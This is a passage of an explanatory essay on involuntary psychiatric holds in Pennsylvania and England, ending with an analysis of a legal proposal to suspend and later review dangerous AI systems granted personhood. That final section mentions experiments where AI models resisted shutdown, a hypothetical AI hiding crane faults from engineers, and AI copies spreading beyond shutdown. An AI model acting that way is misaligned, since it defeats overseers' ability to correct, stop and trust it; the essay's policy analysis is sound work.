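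North Carolina requires two physicians to agree on a hold within 24 hours, which might screen out some doubtful cases. The Pennsylvania patients most like those on a 72-hour hold in California are the ones whose detention was not extended past five days. For them, the estimated rise in deaths was 1.4 points, significant only at the 10 percent level, and the rise in violent-crime charges was not significant. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because hospitals and courts decided whom to keep longer after seeing how the patients were doing.

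A reader of *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), the researchers' post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, asked for more analysis of how long people stayed. The researchers agreed that it would be useful but said they did not have release dates. They also had too few patients to tell whether holds affected some groups differently from others, which is a serious gap because a hospital needs to know which doubtful cases to send home.

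### Other evidence on suicide and coercion

Emanuel and colleagues review several earlier studies that point in a similar direction, though none had near-random assignment. Goldman-Mellor and colleagues (2022) used a large claims data set to compare people whom California emergency departments admitted after deliberate self-harm with people they sent home. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found "no clear evidence that hospitalization reduces suicide risk." The adjustment could not account for anything the doctors noticed but did not record, so hospitalization may have prevented some suicides among the people at highest risk.

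Qin and Nordentoft (2005), using long-term records, found that the risk of suicide was particularly high just after discharge from a psychiatric hospital. This finding alone does not show that the hospital stay caused the deaths, because people enter a psychiatric hospital when they are most unwell, and some leave before they have recovered.

Feeling coerced may also affect how patients fare. Jordan and McNiel (2020) found that patients who felt coerced during admission were more likely to attempt suicide after discharge. In a review, Kallert and colleagues (2008) found that involuntary patients were overrepresented in suicide figures and less likely than voluntary patients to take their medication. The most obvious alternative explanation is severity, since someone in deep despair may be more likely both to resist admission and to attempt suicide later. But if coercion itself adds to the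 risk, hospitals could reduce that risk by explaining decisions and offering choices, even to patients they cannot safely release.

### How well physicians can judge danger

Emergency physicians have to predict rare events after a short conversation. Of 1,000 judgment-call patients sent home, about 11 would die by suicide or overdose within three months and 33 would face a violent-crime charge. At least 956 would have neither outcome. A physician who held all 1,000 would therefore detain more than 20 people for each one who would have died or faced a charge. That would be a lot of people to detain even if holds worked perfectly, and they do not appear to work for this group.

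The differences between physicians are evidence of how uncertain these decisions are. If one physician holds 64 percent of patients and another holds 93 percent of similar patients, they cannot both be using the right threshold. One doctor told Welle that he "rarely" felt certain of his decision by the end of an examination.

Better training may not be enough to prevent mistaken holds. Psychiatrists held fewer people than other physicians, but their patients had similar outcomes, although the sample was too small to detect modest differences. The researchers also tried to predict from the county's records which patients were most at risk, but the results were too imprecise to use. A county that wants fewer mistaken holds may do better to require a second opinion in doubtful cases than to rely on a risk score.

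Physicians also face pressure from exhausted relatives and frightened neighbors, who often push for a hold, hospital administrators told the researchers. Aftab, the psychiatrist who interviewed Welle, was skeptical of the study at first but came to find its data compelling. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Medicine's Awais Aftab weighs in on study linking involuntary psychiatric hospitalization*, he blames a culture of defensive medicine, in which doctors admit patients for fear of being sued. He advises admitting people only "if you're very sure this is what they need."

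### The county's response

Allegheny County DHS (2025) accepted the findings and said that the current system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend" and that the county must invest in new models of care. Emanuel and colleagues estimated that holds lead to about 17 additional deaths a year among first-time patients aged 18 to 64. Their calculation applies the one-year effect to every judgment-call patient. Since physicians already send some of those patients home, 17 is better read as the difference between holding all of them and holding none.

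Releasing more people will not be enough, because people evaluated for a hold do badly whether or not they are hospitalized. Emanuel and colleagues cite an earlier county report, Welle, Montana and colleagues' *Analysis of Allegheny County's Involuntary Hospitalization (302) Program* (2023), which found that 20 percent of them die within five years. Fewer than half get outpatient care after the crisis, according to Allegheny County's *Considering Assisted Outpatient Treatment (AOT)*. The county's community treatment teams, which can visit a patient three to five times a week, serve only about 500 people and had room for about 25 new patients in 2024.

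The county has considered assisted outpatient treatment, in which a court orders a person to follow a treatment plan while living at home. This could help some patients keep their job or home. But it would still be compulsory, and the 302 study did not test it. A hospital could make a smaller change immediately by letting patients call their employer before they go to the ward.

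## England: police detention for 24 hours without a tribunal

Section 136 of the Mental Health Act 1983 lets a police officer in England and Wales detain someone in a mental health crisis for up to 24 hours while a doctor and another mental health professional decide what should happen next. No court or tribunal reviews the case during that time. To detain the person longer, the professionals must use a different section of the Act, and the patient can then challenge the detention at a tribunal. The 24-hour limit is shorter than Pennsylvania's, where one physician can keep a person in the hospital for five days.

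### What the officer must believe

The current text of section 136, *Removal etc of mentally disordered persons without a warrant* (2020), requires that the person appear to the officer to have a mental disorder and to be "in immediate need of care or control." The officer must also think that detention is necessary in the person's interests or to protect others. The section does not mention danger or basic needs such as food and housing, so it is looser than the American criteria.

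The *Mental Health Act 1983* originally limited the police power of detention to places open to the public. Since 2017, officers have been able to use it on railway tracks, rooftops and other private property, but not in a house, flat or room where anyone lives, according to Mental Health Law Online's *S136 text*.

Police need a magistrate's warrant under section 135 to enter a home and remove someone, and a mental health professional has to request it. They can detain someone on the street for the same length of time without a magistrate's approval. The 34 police forces that supplied figures recorded 4,503 section 135 detentions in the year to March 2025.

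Officers cannot avoid needing a warrant by relying on other laws. Mental Health Law Online's *MHA 1983 s135* summarizes the 2011 High Court case *R (Sessay) v South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust*. Police had taken a woman from her home without a warrant, claiming to act in her best interests under the Mental Capacity Act, and she spent 13 hours in a hospital unit before doctors formally detained her. The court held that police can take people who appear mentally disordered to a place of safety only under sections 135 and 136.

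Before using section 136, the officer must, if practicable, consult a health professional. This can be a doctor, a nurse, a paramedic or an approved mental health professional (AMHP), usually a social worker with special training. A nurse with access to the person's records might tell the officer that the person often talks this way and that their care team can visit in an hour. The officer decides whether there is time to call, and does not need the professional's agreement to use section 136.

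### The assessment and what may follow

The officer takes the person to a place of safety, usually an emergency department or a "section 136 suite," a unit that a mental health hospital runs for this purpose. The 24 hours begin when the person arrives, so time in a police car does not count, whereas in California it has counted since 2023.

A doctor then examines the person and an AMHP interviews them. If the doctor finds no mental disorder, the detention ends. Otherwise, it ends when staff have completed the assessment and arranged any care the person needs, or when the time runs out. *Section 136*, a guide for patients from the private hospital group Cygnet, explains that the detention can be extended by up to 12 hours if staff could not assess the person in time. The doctor responsible for the assessment must authorize the extension, and the reason must be the person's condition, such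 as being too drunk to interview. A shortage of beds or staff is not a legal reason.

The Act's rules on compulsory psychiatric treatment do not apply during this period. Staff need the person's consent to give medication, or must rely on the general law for patients who cannot consent.

After the assessment, the person may go home, agree to enter a hospital or be detained under section 2, which allows up to 28 days for a fuller assessment. Section 2 normally requires recommendations from two doctors, at least one with approved psychiatric expertise, and an application by an approved mental health professional (AMHP). The AMHP acts on behalf of the local authority, not the hospital, and can refuse to apply even if both doctors recommend detention.

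A section 2 patient has 14 days to apply to the First-tier Tribunal, which must hear the case within seven days of receiving the application. The panel has a judge, a doctor and a third member with relevant experience, and the patient gets a free lawyer. As in New York, a hearing takes place only if someone requests it, so a patient who does not apply could spend the full 28 days in the hospital without one.

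Suppose officers had found Marta, the invented patient from earlier sections, on an English motorway, and she had reached an emergency department at 5:30 pm on Monday. Staff would have until 5:30 pm on Tuesday to assess her. If they detained her under section 2 that afternoon and she applied to the tribunal the same evening, it would have to hear her case by the following Tuesday, a day later than her automatic hearing in California. But an officer, two doctors and an AMHP would already have had to decide, all within about a day, that she needed to be detained.

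### From 72 hours to 24

Until December 2017, section 136 allowed detention for up to 72 hours, the same as a 5150 hold. This was hard to justify because an English detention was meant only for assessing the person and arranging what followed, whereas a California facility can also use the time for treatment. In 2014, a review by the Department of Health and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, recommended a limit of 24 hours.

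The other complaint was that people in crisis were waiting in police cells. The Policing and Crime Act 2017 banned the use of cells for anyone under 18. For adults, regulations allow a cell only if the person's behavior poses an imminent risk of serious injury or death, no other place of safety in the area can manage that risk, and a health professional will be available.

The use of police cells for people in mental health crisis fell by more than half in 2015–16, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council statement *Use of police cells for those in mental health crisis more than halves*. A health minister said £15 million of funding had helped make care available elsewhere. The 2017 change in the law came too late to explain this drop, though it may have helped to keep cell use low.

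The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025) counted 354 people held in police stations under section 136 in the year to March 2025, about 1 percent of detentions where the location was known. None was recorded as a child. For 307 of the 354, police gave a reason:

- About 77 percent were already in custody, for example after an arrest, and the legal conditions for using a cell were met.
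- Another 15 percent were already in custody, but the conditions were not met. Police kept them there because they had nowhere more suitable to take them.
- The remaining 24 people came from outside, and most of them did not meet the conditions either.

That means police held roughly 60 people in cells in breach of the regulations, about a fifth of those with a recorded reason. The number is small nationally, but the most common explanation was that there was nowhere else to take people, which a stricter rule would not fix.

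### From suites to emergency departments

Recorded detentions rose after the shorter limit took effect. The APCC (2017), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, reported 26,328 uses of section 136 in the year before the change. The Home Office recorded 31,779 detentions in England and Wales in the year to March 2025. Some of the increase may reflect better recording. *Stop and search, arrests, and mental health detentions, March 2026* (Home Office, 2026) extends the series by another year.

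In 2016–17, most detained people went to a section 136 suite or another health-based place of safety. Now just over half go to an emergency department.

| Year to March | Emergency department | Health-based place of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 8% | 85% |
| 2023 | 39% | 58% |
| 2024 | 47% | 51% |
| 2025 | 51% | 47% |

The Home Office changed its instructions between 2023 and 2024. Police now record the emergency department as the place of safety even if the person first went there with an injury, so part of that year's jump comes from the change in recording. The shift was well under way before then.

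An emergency department is the right place to treat someone who has taken an overdose or, like Marta, has a deep cut, but it is a poor place to wait for a psychiatric assessment. *Mental health crisis care* (2026), by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, found that people can stay there for long periods because assessments are late or no psychiatric bed is available. *Mental Health Crisis Care* (2026), a summary of the report by the law firm Mills & Reeve, adds that people with mental health problems are three times as likely as others to stay more than 12 hours. One organization described a young person who had waited six weeks. These figures cover all mental health patients, not only those police brought in.

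The rule depends on several professionals being available to act within a day, but the investigators also found that doctors and AMHPs were in short supply, and that teams disagreed about who was responsible for a patient once the patient met the criteria for detention.

### Detention past the limit

The official statistics do not include how long people stay under section 136. One of the few detailed sets of figures comes from South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, which the woman in *Sessay* sued, and covers the place of safety at the Maudsley Hospital. A member of a mental health law forum obtained the figures under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them as *Section 136* (2026).

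| Year to March | Arrivals | Stayed past 24 hours | Average time past the limit | Longest wait | Later detained under section 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 588 | 326 (55%) | 62 hours | 189 hours | 56% |
| 2024 | 545 | 356 (65%) | 68 hours | 325 hours | 58% |
| 2025 | 525 | 348 (66%) | 79 hours | 756 hours | 59% |

The longest wait in the last year was 756 hours, which is more than a month and longer than the maximum section 2 detention. Doctors may have extended some detentions by up to 12 hours, so the forum post goes too far in treating every stay beyond 24 hours as unlawful. About 52 of the 348 people had left before 36 hours. Even if all of them had valid extensions, 56 percent of arrivals that year stayed longer than the 36-hour maximum under section 136.

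Arrivals fell over the three years while overruns grew, so the overruns were not due to police bringing in more people. A shortage of ward beds is the more likely cause. The figures cover only one London unit and cannot represent the whole country, and they were published in a forum post rather than an audited report. The person who obtained them plans to send the same questions to every mental health trust, after regional health bodies replied that they did not hold the information.

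An AMHP must address a section 2 application to a particular hospital, so the application may stall if no hospital has a bed, even when both doctors have recommended detention. A similar rule in Virginia led to Gus Deeds's release in 2013, but people at the Maudsley stayed in the unit.

One contributor to the forum argues that hospitals should use section 2 in the place of safety instead of waiting for a ward bed. This would give the patient a clear legal status and a right to apply to the tribunal, though it would not make the unit more comfortable. Another contributor, writing as a patient, describes being held several times in what staff called a "common law" gray area, with papers dated from the day of transfer to a ward. If that is common, some patients lose days of access to a tribunal because the local health service has no free beds.

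### How many are admitted

In the final year of the figures, 59 percent of people at the Maudsley were detained under section 2. The rest went home or agreed to stay, except for a few who were detained under a section meant for longer treatment.

National figures are much less useful because they almost certainly miss many cases, and NHS Digital warns that its data are incomplete. Its *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2024-25* lists 3,253 detentions in England that followed a place-of-safety order, equal to about a tenth of the police total for England and Wales. The Maudsley's 310 section 2 detentions alone would make up nearly a tenth of the 3,253, although the unit received fewer than 2 percent of the people police detained.

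Wales publishes a different measure. Between April and June 2026, police there used section 136 powers 549 times, according to the Welsh Government. Of everyone detained under section 135 or 136, 44 percent left after the assessment with a plan for mental health care in the community. That suggests many people needed help but not a hospital bed. The admission rate can't be worked out from this figure, because others may have gone home without a plan.

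### When police stop answering calls

Under a policy called Right Care, Right Person, police forces now attend fewer mental health calls. Officers still go when someone may have committed a crime or there is an immediate risk of serious harm, but they expect health services to deal with most other cases.

Community Care's *10% drop in section 136 detention numbers* reported that detentions fell from 34,685 to 31,213 in 2023–24, which police chiefs attributed partly to the policy. The Home Office found a further fall of 5 percent the following year on comparable figures. The published total rose to 31,779, but the Metropolitan Police had found 1,614 detentions missing from its 2023–24 figures, and another force had resumed reporting.

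Fewer detentions could mean that officers have stopped detaining people who only needed a nurse, or that nobody reaches some people until they are much more ill. The police figures do not show which explanation is right, because they leave out people whom officers never met. Detentions in England under the Act as a whole rose by 7.1 percent in 2025–26, according to NHS Digital's *Mental Health Act Statistics, Annual Figures, 2025-26*, although gaps in the data affect that comparison too.

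Mills & Reeve report that staff told the safety investigators section 136 cases had become harder to manage since the policy began. The investigators are also studying how emergency phone lines respond to people in crisis and expect to publish their findings in April 2027. The findings may reveal more about people who call and get no police response.

### The Mental Health Act 2025

The Mental Health Act 2025 became law on December 18, 2025, according to *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*. It amends the 1983 Act and removes police stations from the list of places of safety. *Five human rights changes in the Mental Health Act 2025*, by the human rights charity BIHR, explains that long detention in an unsuitable place can violate a person's right to private life, or even the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment.

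This change is not yet in force. The provisions that took effect on February 18, 2026, mostly concern prisoners who need hospital treatment and offenders conditionally discharged from hospital. As of July 2026, Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*, which tracks the reform, gave no timetable for the remaining provisions. The Royal College of Psychiatrists warns in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) that the whole Act may take ten years to implement.

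When the ban begins, it will affect few people, most of them already under arrest when an officer uses section 136. They will need somewhere else to go, but a contributor to BIHR's evidence to Parliament warned that demand for the suites already exceeds capacity. Some will probably wait in emergency departments. The Act also gives section 2 patients 21 days to apply to the tribunal instead of 14, but it does not add a review to the first 24 hours.

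### The European human-rights rule

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the United Kingdom. Article 5 allows states to detain "persons of unsound mind," but anyone detained must be able to have a court decide quickly whether the detention is lawful. The European Court of Human Rights has explained in three judgments how Article 5 applies to emergencies.

***Winterwerp v. Netherlands* (1979).** In 1968, a Dutch mayor ordered Frits Winterwerp's emergency confinement in a psychiatric hospital. Six weeks later a court committed him at his wife's request, and judges renewed the order year after year based on medical reports. They never heard from Winterwerp, and a prosecutor kept some of his requests for release from reaching a court.

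The Strasbourg judges set three conditions for detaining someone on mental health grounds:

1. Except in an emergency, objective medical evidence must show that the person has a genuine mental disorder.
2. The disorder must be serious enough to justify compulsory confinement.
3. The confinement can continue only as long as the disorder does.

The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Winterwerp's detention met these conditions, but held that the Netherlands had violated his right to have a court review it. The judges hesitated over the six weeks of emergency confinement, which is far longer than England's 24 hours, but did not find it unlawful.

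*X v. United Kingdom* (1981) concerned a man who had been sent to Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, after wounding a colleague. In 1974 he was living at home on conditional discharge when his wife told a probation officer that she was worried about his behavior. The Home Secretary ordered his recall the same day, and police took him back to Broadmoor without a medical examination.

The Court held that the emergency recall was lawful, because authorities cannot always arrange a thorough examination before acting to protect the public. It found a violation in the review available afterwards, because English judges hearing a habeas corpus application would check only whether the Home Secretary had used his powers properly, not whether X was still ill enough to need detention. A court reviewing longer confinement must be able to examine whether the patient still needs to be detained and to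 order release. Parliament responded by giving tribunals the power to discharge patients like X.

The judgment also supports the way section 136 works. The judges thought habeas corpus could be enough for an emergency measure, provided it was short. English law relies on that exception for the first day, but the exception is a much weaker basis for detaining someone for a week in a unit meant for 24 hours.

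*M.S. v. United Kingdom* (2012) concerned a man whom Birmingham police detained under section 136 in December 2004, after finding him agitated in a parked car, sounding the horn. They later found his aunt seriously injured. Doctors concluded that he needed a secure psychiatric unit, but staff took days to arrange a place. He spent more than three days in a police cell, where he shouted, took off his clothes, hit his head on the wall and smeared himself with feces.

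The Court held that his treatment was degrading and violated Article 3, even though nobody had intended to humiliate him and the police had tried to get him moved. Article 3 allows no exceptions, so neither good grounds for detaining someone nor a shortage of suitable places excuses degrading conditions.

In *M.H. v. United Kingdom* (2013), the Court considered a woman with Down syndrome who was detained under section 2 but could not apply to the tribunal herself. It found a violation during her first weeks of detention, because a right to a hearing is of little use to someone who cannot exercise it and has no one able to exercise it for them. The Ninth Circuit had taken much the same view of habeas corpus in 1981.

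### Several professionals but no judge

For someone whom police detain by mistake, a quick assessment is probably better than a hearing, because a doctor and an approved mental health professional can send the person home the same evening. A judge would need a file, a lawyer and a time slot, and even Virginia's commitment hearing can come three days after a detention order. The English assessment also separates the roles more than Pennsylvania's does, since one doctor alone cannot turn a police detention into a month in the hospital.

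The doctors and the approved mental health professional (AMHP) decide what the person needs now, not whether the officer had good reason to detain them. A person who goes home after ten hours cannot appeal to the tribunal, and a habeas petition would be pointless by then. They can sue, but the Mental Health Act 1983 requires the High Court's permission first and generally protects anyone who acted in good faith and with reasonable care. In 2007, the country's highest court rejected a claim by a man detained under section 136 because he had sued without that permission.

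The professionals also work within the services that run out of beds. An AMHP may be independent of the hospital's doctors but still be unable to make a bed available. When the 24 hours expire, nobody has to notify anyone outside those services. In California, a hospital must at least notify a patients' rights advocate when someone is still waiting after 72 hours.

If judges reviewed every section 136 detention on the first day, they would have to conduct more than 30,000 reviews a year, many for people who would be released before a judge could consider their case. Reviewing only those still held when the lawful period ends would be far more manageable. At the Maudsley, this would have meant about one case a day. A tribunal judge could hear these cases by telephone, as New Hampshire courts do for patients waiting in emergency departments.

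The judge could order release, or require the hospital to use section 2 if the doctors and AMHP support it. The judge should not be able to extend detention under section 136. If a telephone call could make an overrun lawful, the hospital would have less reason to find a bed on time.

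## A proposal to suspend AI systems first and review them soon after

In December 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that giving AI systems rights would eventually mean people were not allowed to shut them down. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that states already detain people who have rights, under civil commitment and quarantine laws. They propose that if some future AI systems become legal persons, the state should be able to suspend a dangerous one immediately and review the decision soon afterwards.

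Alexander and Simon do not claim such rights for current systems. They judge that today's language models do not meet the leading criteria for personhood, and they do not advocate building systems that would. They write that a ban on developing such systems may well be "Plan A," with their procedure as a Plan B in case someone builds them anyway.

### Bengio's objection

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, based his warning on experiments in which AI models resisted shutdown. Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation* reports his remarks and adds that the experiments do not suggest the models are sentient. The behavior more likely comes from patterns in their training data and because they don't follow instructions reliably.

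He also worries about users. Many become attached to a chatbot because it seems to have a personality and goals, and he expects this impression of consciousness to lead to bad decisions. He compared advanced AI to a hostile alien species and asked whether people would offer the aliens citizenship or defend themselves.

Alexander and Simon name Yuval Harari, Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman as others who have recently raised the same concern. The Future of Life Institute put it bluntly in the title of a podcast episode with Anthony Aguirre, *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. Several US states have passed or proposed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems.

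### The argument for suspension

An earlier reply to Bengio, the blog post *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* (2026), points out that states put people in jail without denying that they have rights. Alexander and Simon's argument is more detailed and has four premises:

1. An AI person would have a fundamental right to continue existing. They treat this as a working hypothesis.
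2. Suspension preserves the system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its state (its memory and whatever it was computing when it stopped). It can restart later, so suspension limits its liberty but does not end its existence.
3. The state may limit liberty to prevent grave harm.
4. The state must provide due process, including notice, an impartial decision-maker and a chance to appeal.

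Human rights law generally requires the state to use the least restrictive measure that will work. If suspension removes the danger, the state cannot justify deletion, particularly when the system has not yet harmed anyone. Alexander and Simon therefore accept a mandatory off-switch but expect the law to make permanent deletion much harder.

The second premise matters most because it lets *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* use the law of detention instead of the law of capital punishment. The earlier blog post described suspended animation as a severe violation of an AI system's rights that public safety could still justify. The paper instead treats suspension as affecting only liberty, which the law routinely restricts.

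They also argue that rights could make shutdown easier. In the "off-switch game," a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a system's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose. A system that expects deletion has more to lose than one with a legal guarantee that it will be restarted. If the guarantee is credible, the system may lose less by cooperating than by resisting.

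Whether that condition would be met is doubtful. The law also limits how long people can be detained, yet stays at the Maudsley Hospital in London often exceeded those limits. An AI system that can weigh a promise of early review could also learn how often governments have broken similar promises.

### Which systems would qualify

The proposal applies only to systems that a state recognizes as "natural persons," whose rights exist whether or not a government grants them. Corporations are also legal persons, but the state creates and can dissolve them. If an AI system had only a corporation's kind of personhood, the state would already have the power to shut it down.

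Alexander and Simon suggest that a natural AI person might need the ability to reason, autonomy, a persistent identity and perhaps consciousness. It should also be strongly inclined to act morally and able to make and keep promises. They leave the final list to lawmakers.

A system that nobody could align with acceptable values would probably fail these tests, and then no right would prevent people from switching it off. Bengio's hostile aliens would therefore get no rights under this proposal. The remaining disagreement is about whether governments would classify systems correctly. If millions of users believed that their chatbot was a person, a legislature might recognize it on weak evidence.

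Such a mistake would do less damage under a suspend-first rule. The state could still stop the system immediately, but it would have to defend the suspension at every review and would find it hard to delete the system.

Bengio's objection is stronger when applied to those reviews. A right to review means little unless the reviewer can order release, and reviewers sometimes release people who may still be dangerous. A New Hampshire judge did this with Jane Doe because her hearing was late. The consequences could be far worse if a court restarted a powerful AI system because a board had met two days late. Alexander and Simon show that rights are compatible with an off-switch, but they don't show that a system with rights would always stay off when it should.

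### The procedure

The preventive version of the procedure, for a system that has not yet caused serious harm, has five stages:

1. **Monitoring.** A specialized AI system without legal personhood watches for signs of danger. Alexander and Simon suggest Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues that would keep a system's problem-solving ability but minimize its goals and its power to act. Every AI person also promises to report any dangerous goals it detects in itself.
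2. **Temporary suspension.** When an AI person meets the published risk indicators, the monitoring system disables it.
3. **Representation.** Each AI person names an agent in advance, who may be a human or another AI system, and the government keeps a register of these agents. If the suspended system has not named one, the reviewers appoint one.
4. **Review.** A board of humans and AI persons hears the evidence. The agent represents the system unless it can safely take part in a virtual hearing.
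5. **Decision.** The board restores the system or keeps it suspended, subject to appeal and further reviews.

Suppose a port relies on an AI person to direct its cranes. At 2 am on a Tuesday, the monitoring system finds that 40 crane faults are missing from the reports the AI person sends to the port's engineers. This meets the risk indicator for concealment, so the monitoring system suspends the AI person and saves its weights and state. The AI person's agent, a lawyer, discovers that the port changed its reporting form on Monday and that the new form rejects certain fault codes.

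If the board believes the lawyer, it should restart the system. If logs show that the system classified the faults as serious and then deleted them, the board should probably keep it suspended. The proposal does not specify whether the board has to meet on Wednesday or six months later.

A system that has already caused serious harm would be suspended and then tried, with a higher burden of proof. Punishments could include permanent alteration or deletion, which Alexander and Simon would treat as a death penalty. They have not decided what should happen to a system that failed to report its own dangerous goals.

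### Comparison with emergency psychiatric holds

| | Emergency psychiatric hold | Proposed suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of mental illness, usually with danger or an inability to meet basic needs | Risk indicators, not yet defined |
| Who acts first | An officer, clinician or magistrate | An AI system without personhood |
| Wait for a hearing | 1 to 34 days in US state laws in 2021 | No number given |
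| Reviewer | A hearing officer, judge or tribunal | A board of humans and AI persons |
| The detained party's voice | The person can usually speak, though medication may affect them | An agent, or a virtual hearing if safe |
| If the deadline passes | Release in some places, continued detention in others | Not addressed |

The proposal has the same sequence and justification as an emergency hold. The closest similarity is that both allow detention based on a prediction about someone who may have done nothing wrong. They differ mostly in the details that determine how well a hold works.

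#### False alarms

An officer placing a 5150 hold in California must be able to state specific facts about one person. A risk indicator could be just as specific, like the missing fault reports, or it could be a score that nobody can explain. An agent can investigate missing reports but can do little about an unexplained score. Alexander and Simon do not discuss such scores, but they require an evidence-based process with public rules, which should exclude them.

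Even an accurate monitoring system would produce many false alarms if dangerous systems were rare. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 AI persons are dangerous, and the monitoring system correctly classifies 99 percent of both the dangerous and the safe ones. It will suspend about 10 dangerous systems and 100 safe ones, so about ten in every eleven suspensions will be mistakes. These mistakes may be acceptable if the danger is a catastrophe and the safe systems restart the next day, but they are much harder to accept if the safe systems wait a year.

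The physicians in Pennsylvania made different mistakes from one another. A single monitoring system would be more consistent, but if it misread a harmless pattern, it could suspend every AI person that showed that pattern.

Alexander and Simon expect the use of probabilities to be the most controversial part of their proposal. They cite as precedents software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, laws that keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences, and no-fly lists. The first two apply to people charged with or convicted of a crime. Emergency holds are a closer precedent because they do not require a crime, but the predictions used to justify them can be very uncertain.

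#### The reviewers

A board can correct false alarms only if it is independent. Alexander and Simon suggest that one government agency might run the whole process. If that agency chose the risk indicators, operated the monitoring system and appointed the board, its members would be checking their employer's work. The board would need to be as free to reject the monitoring system's findings as England's approved mental health professionals are to reject doctors' recommendations.

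Its AI members might share the monitoring system's blind spots if they came from the same developer. They might also be too lenient toward a system built like themselves. Alexander and Simon do not explain how a government would choose these members.

#### Speaking for a system that is off

A suspended system cannot ask for a hearing, so review has to be automatic. In this respect the proposal is closer to California's certification review hearing than to New York's hearing on request. The proposal also gives every suspended system a representative, which avoids a problem with psychiatric holds, where some patients are too ill to find one.

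But the agent cannot ask the client what happened and has only the records to go on. Florangel Rodriguez could at least dispute her doctor's notes. If the port system's records are wrong or incomplete, its agent may never find the explanation that the system could have given in a minute.

A virtual hearing would solve this, but Alexander and Simon accept that it may sometimes be too risky. A simpler safeguard would be to let each AI person keep a running record of the reasons for its decisions, which its agent could read after a suspension. A system with something to hide could write misleading explanations, so the board would have to compare them with other evidence.

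#### When the time runs out

The proposal describes suspension as temporary and calls for reviews at set intervals. It does not set the length of the first suspension or specify what happens if the board fails to meet. Alexander and Simon suggest that the government should bear the burden of justifying continued suspension at later reviews. This favors restarting a system when the government's evidence is weak, but only once a review takes place.

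Automatic release put Gus Deeds's family at risk when the time limit on his emergency custody expired in Virginia, and automatically restarting a suspended AI system could put many more people at risk. But if the system stays off by default, the agency has little reason to hurry. Hospitals are under some pressure to discharge patients because beds are scarce and staff have to care for everyone admitted. A suspended AI system needs only storage, so the agency could easily leave thousands of them waiting.

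Officials would also fear a wrongful restart more than a wrongful suspension, because a wrongful suspension, like a wrongful hold, might go unnoticed. One solution is to send the case to a judge automatically if the board misses its deadline. The judge could restart the system, allow it to run with fewer powers, or keep it suspended for a short fixed period while the board hears the case. The agency could also be required to compensate the system's users for each day of delay.

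### What a suspended system loses

Alexander and Simon compare suspension to dreamless sleep. The suspended system feels nothing and does not age, and they argue that it gives up no future opportunities. A person on a psychiatric hold experiences the confinement and loses that time.

This is a good reason to think a short suspension does less harm than a short detention, but the claim about opportunities is doubtful. The port cannot leave its cranes idle, so it will probably replace the system within days. If the board restarts it three years later, the system will have lost its position, its knowledge will be out of date, and the people it worked with may have left. In Pennsylvania, holds appeared to reduce people's earnings after they went home. A suspension could cause a system similar losses after it restarts, even though the system did not experience the suspension itself.

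The limited harm from suspension also affects how much due process a system could claim. One factor in the *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test is the private interest at stake. If suspension does the system almost no harm, that interest is weak and a court might allow a long wait for review. Anyone who wants early reviews therefore has to show that the harm grows as the suspension continues.

Alexander and Simon accept that a suspension that becomes permanent is equivalent to deletion. In the hard cases, nobody decides to make it permanent. For example, a board might renew a suspension every year for 50 years because each year it finds the risk slightly too high. They suggest that to prevent this, the government might have to check at each review whether new alignment research could fix the system, and spend a certain amount each year on such research.

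Storage also has to last. Alexander and Simon cite a commitment by the AI company Anthropic to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. They treat this as proof that preservation need not be ruinously expensive. But the commitment covers only the weights, and their definition of suspension also requires the system's state. Restarting the port system from its weights alone might leave it with no memory of the port. A company's promise also gives little protection if the company fails, so a public archive would be safer.

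#### Retraining

The board might offer to restart a system only after retraining, which Alexander and Simon compare to psychiatric treatment. They expect this to be controversial and want courts to give it the highest level of scrutiny. Retraining fits their argument less well than suspension does, because they define the right to continued existence as including a single identity with "integrity and autonomy," and retraining might change the values that make up that identity.

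They suggest distinguishing education from brainwashing, and preferring education where possible. Teaching the port system to use the new fault form would clearly be education. Removing its objections to how the port treats its workers would be much closer to brainwashing, even if the port then found the system easier to work with. Many cases would fall between the two, and the agency would need a rule for them before it started retraining any system.

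### Copies

Unlike a patient held in a hospital, an AI system may have many copies running at once, and suspending one does not stop the others.

Bengio himself warned in a World Economic Forum podcast that if AI systems managed to copy themselves across many computers, people could not just pull the plug. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider it relatively straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centers. They think shutdown would be much harder, and might not be technically feasible, if the system had spread widely across personal computers. If shutdown were not feasible, the monitoring system could not use its legal authority.

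Copies make it hard to decide what to suspend, even if they all stay where their owners put them. Suppose 500 ports run copies of the crane system with the same weights, and one copy starts hiding faults. The state cannot detain a man because his twin brother is dangerous, but if this tendency comes from the shared weights, the other 499 copies probably have it too. If it comes from something that happened at one port, they may be perfectly safe.

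Quarantine law fits this case better than commitment law, because health officials may isolate people who were exposed to a disease before knowing who is infected. The state could suspend all 500 copies while it looked for the cause, and restart the copies at the other ports if it found the cause at one port. The suspension would need a strict time limit, since most of the copies might be harmless and 500 ports would be without their systems.

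Alexander and Simon partly avoid the problem by requiring a persistent identity for personhood. They note that a language model can have billions of short-lived instances and that it is hard to say which of these, if any, is the individual. A robot could be easier to identify if its hardware held all of its memory, did all of its thinking and could not be backed up. But it would also be easier to destroy by accident, because if its hardware failed during a suspension, there would be no backup to restore.

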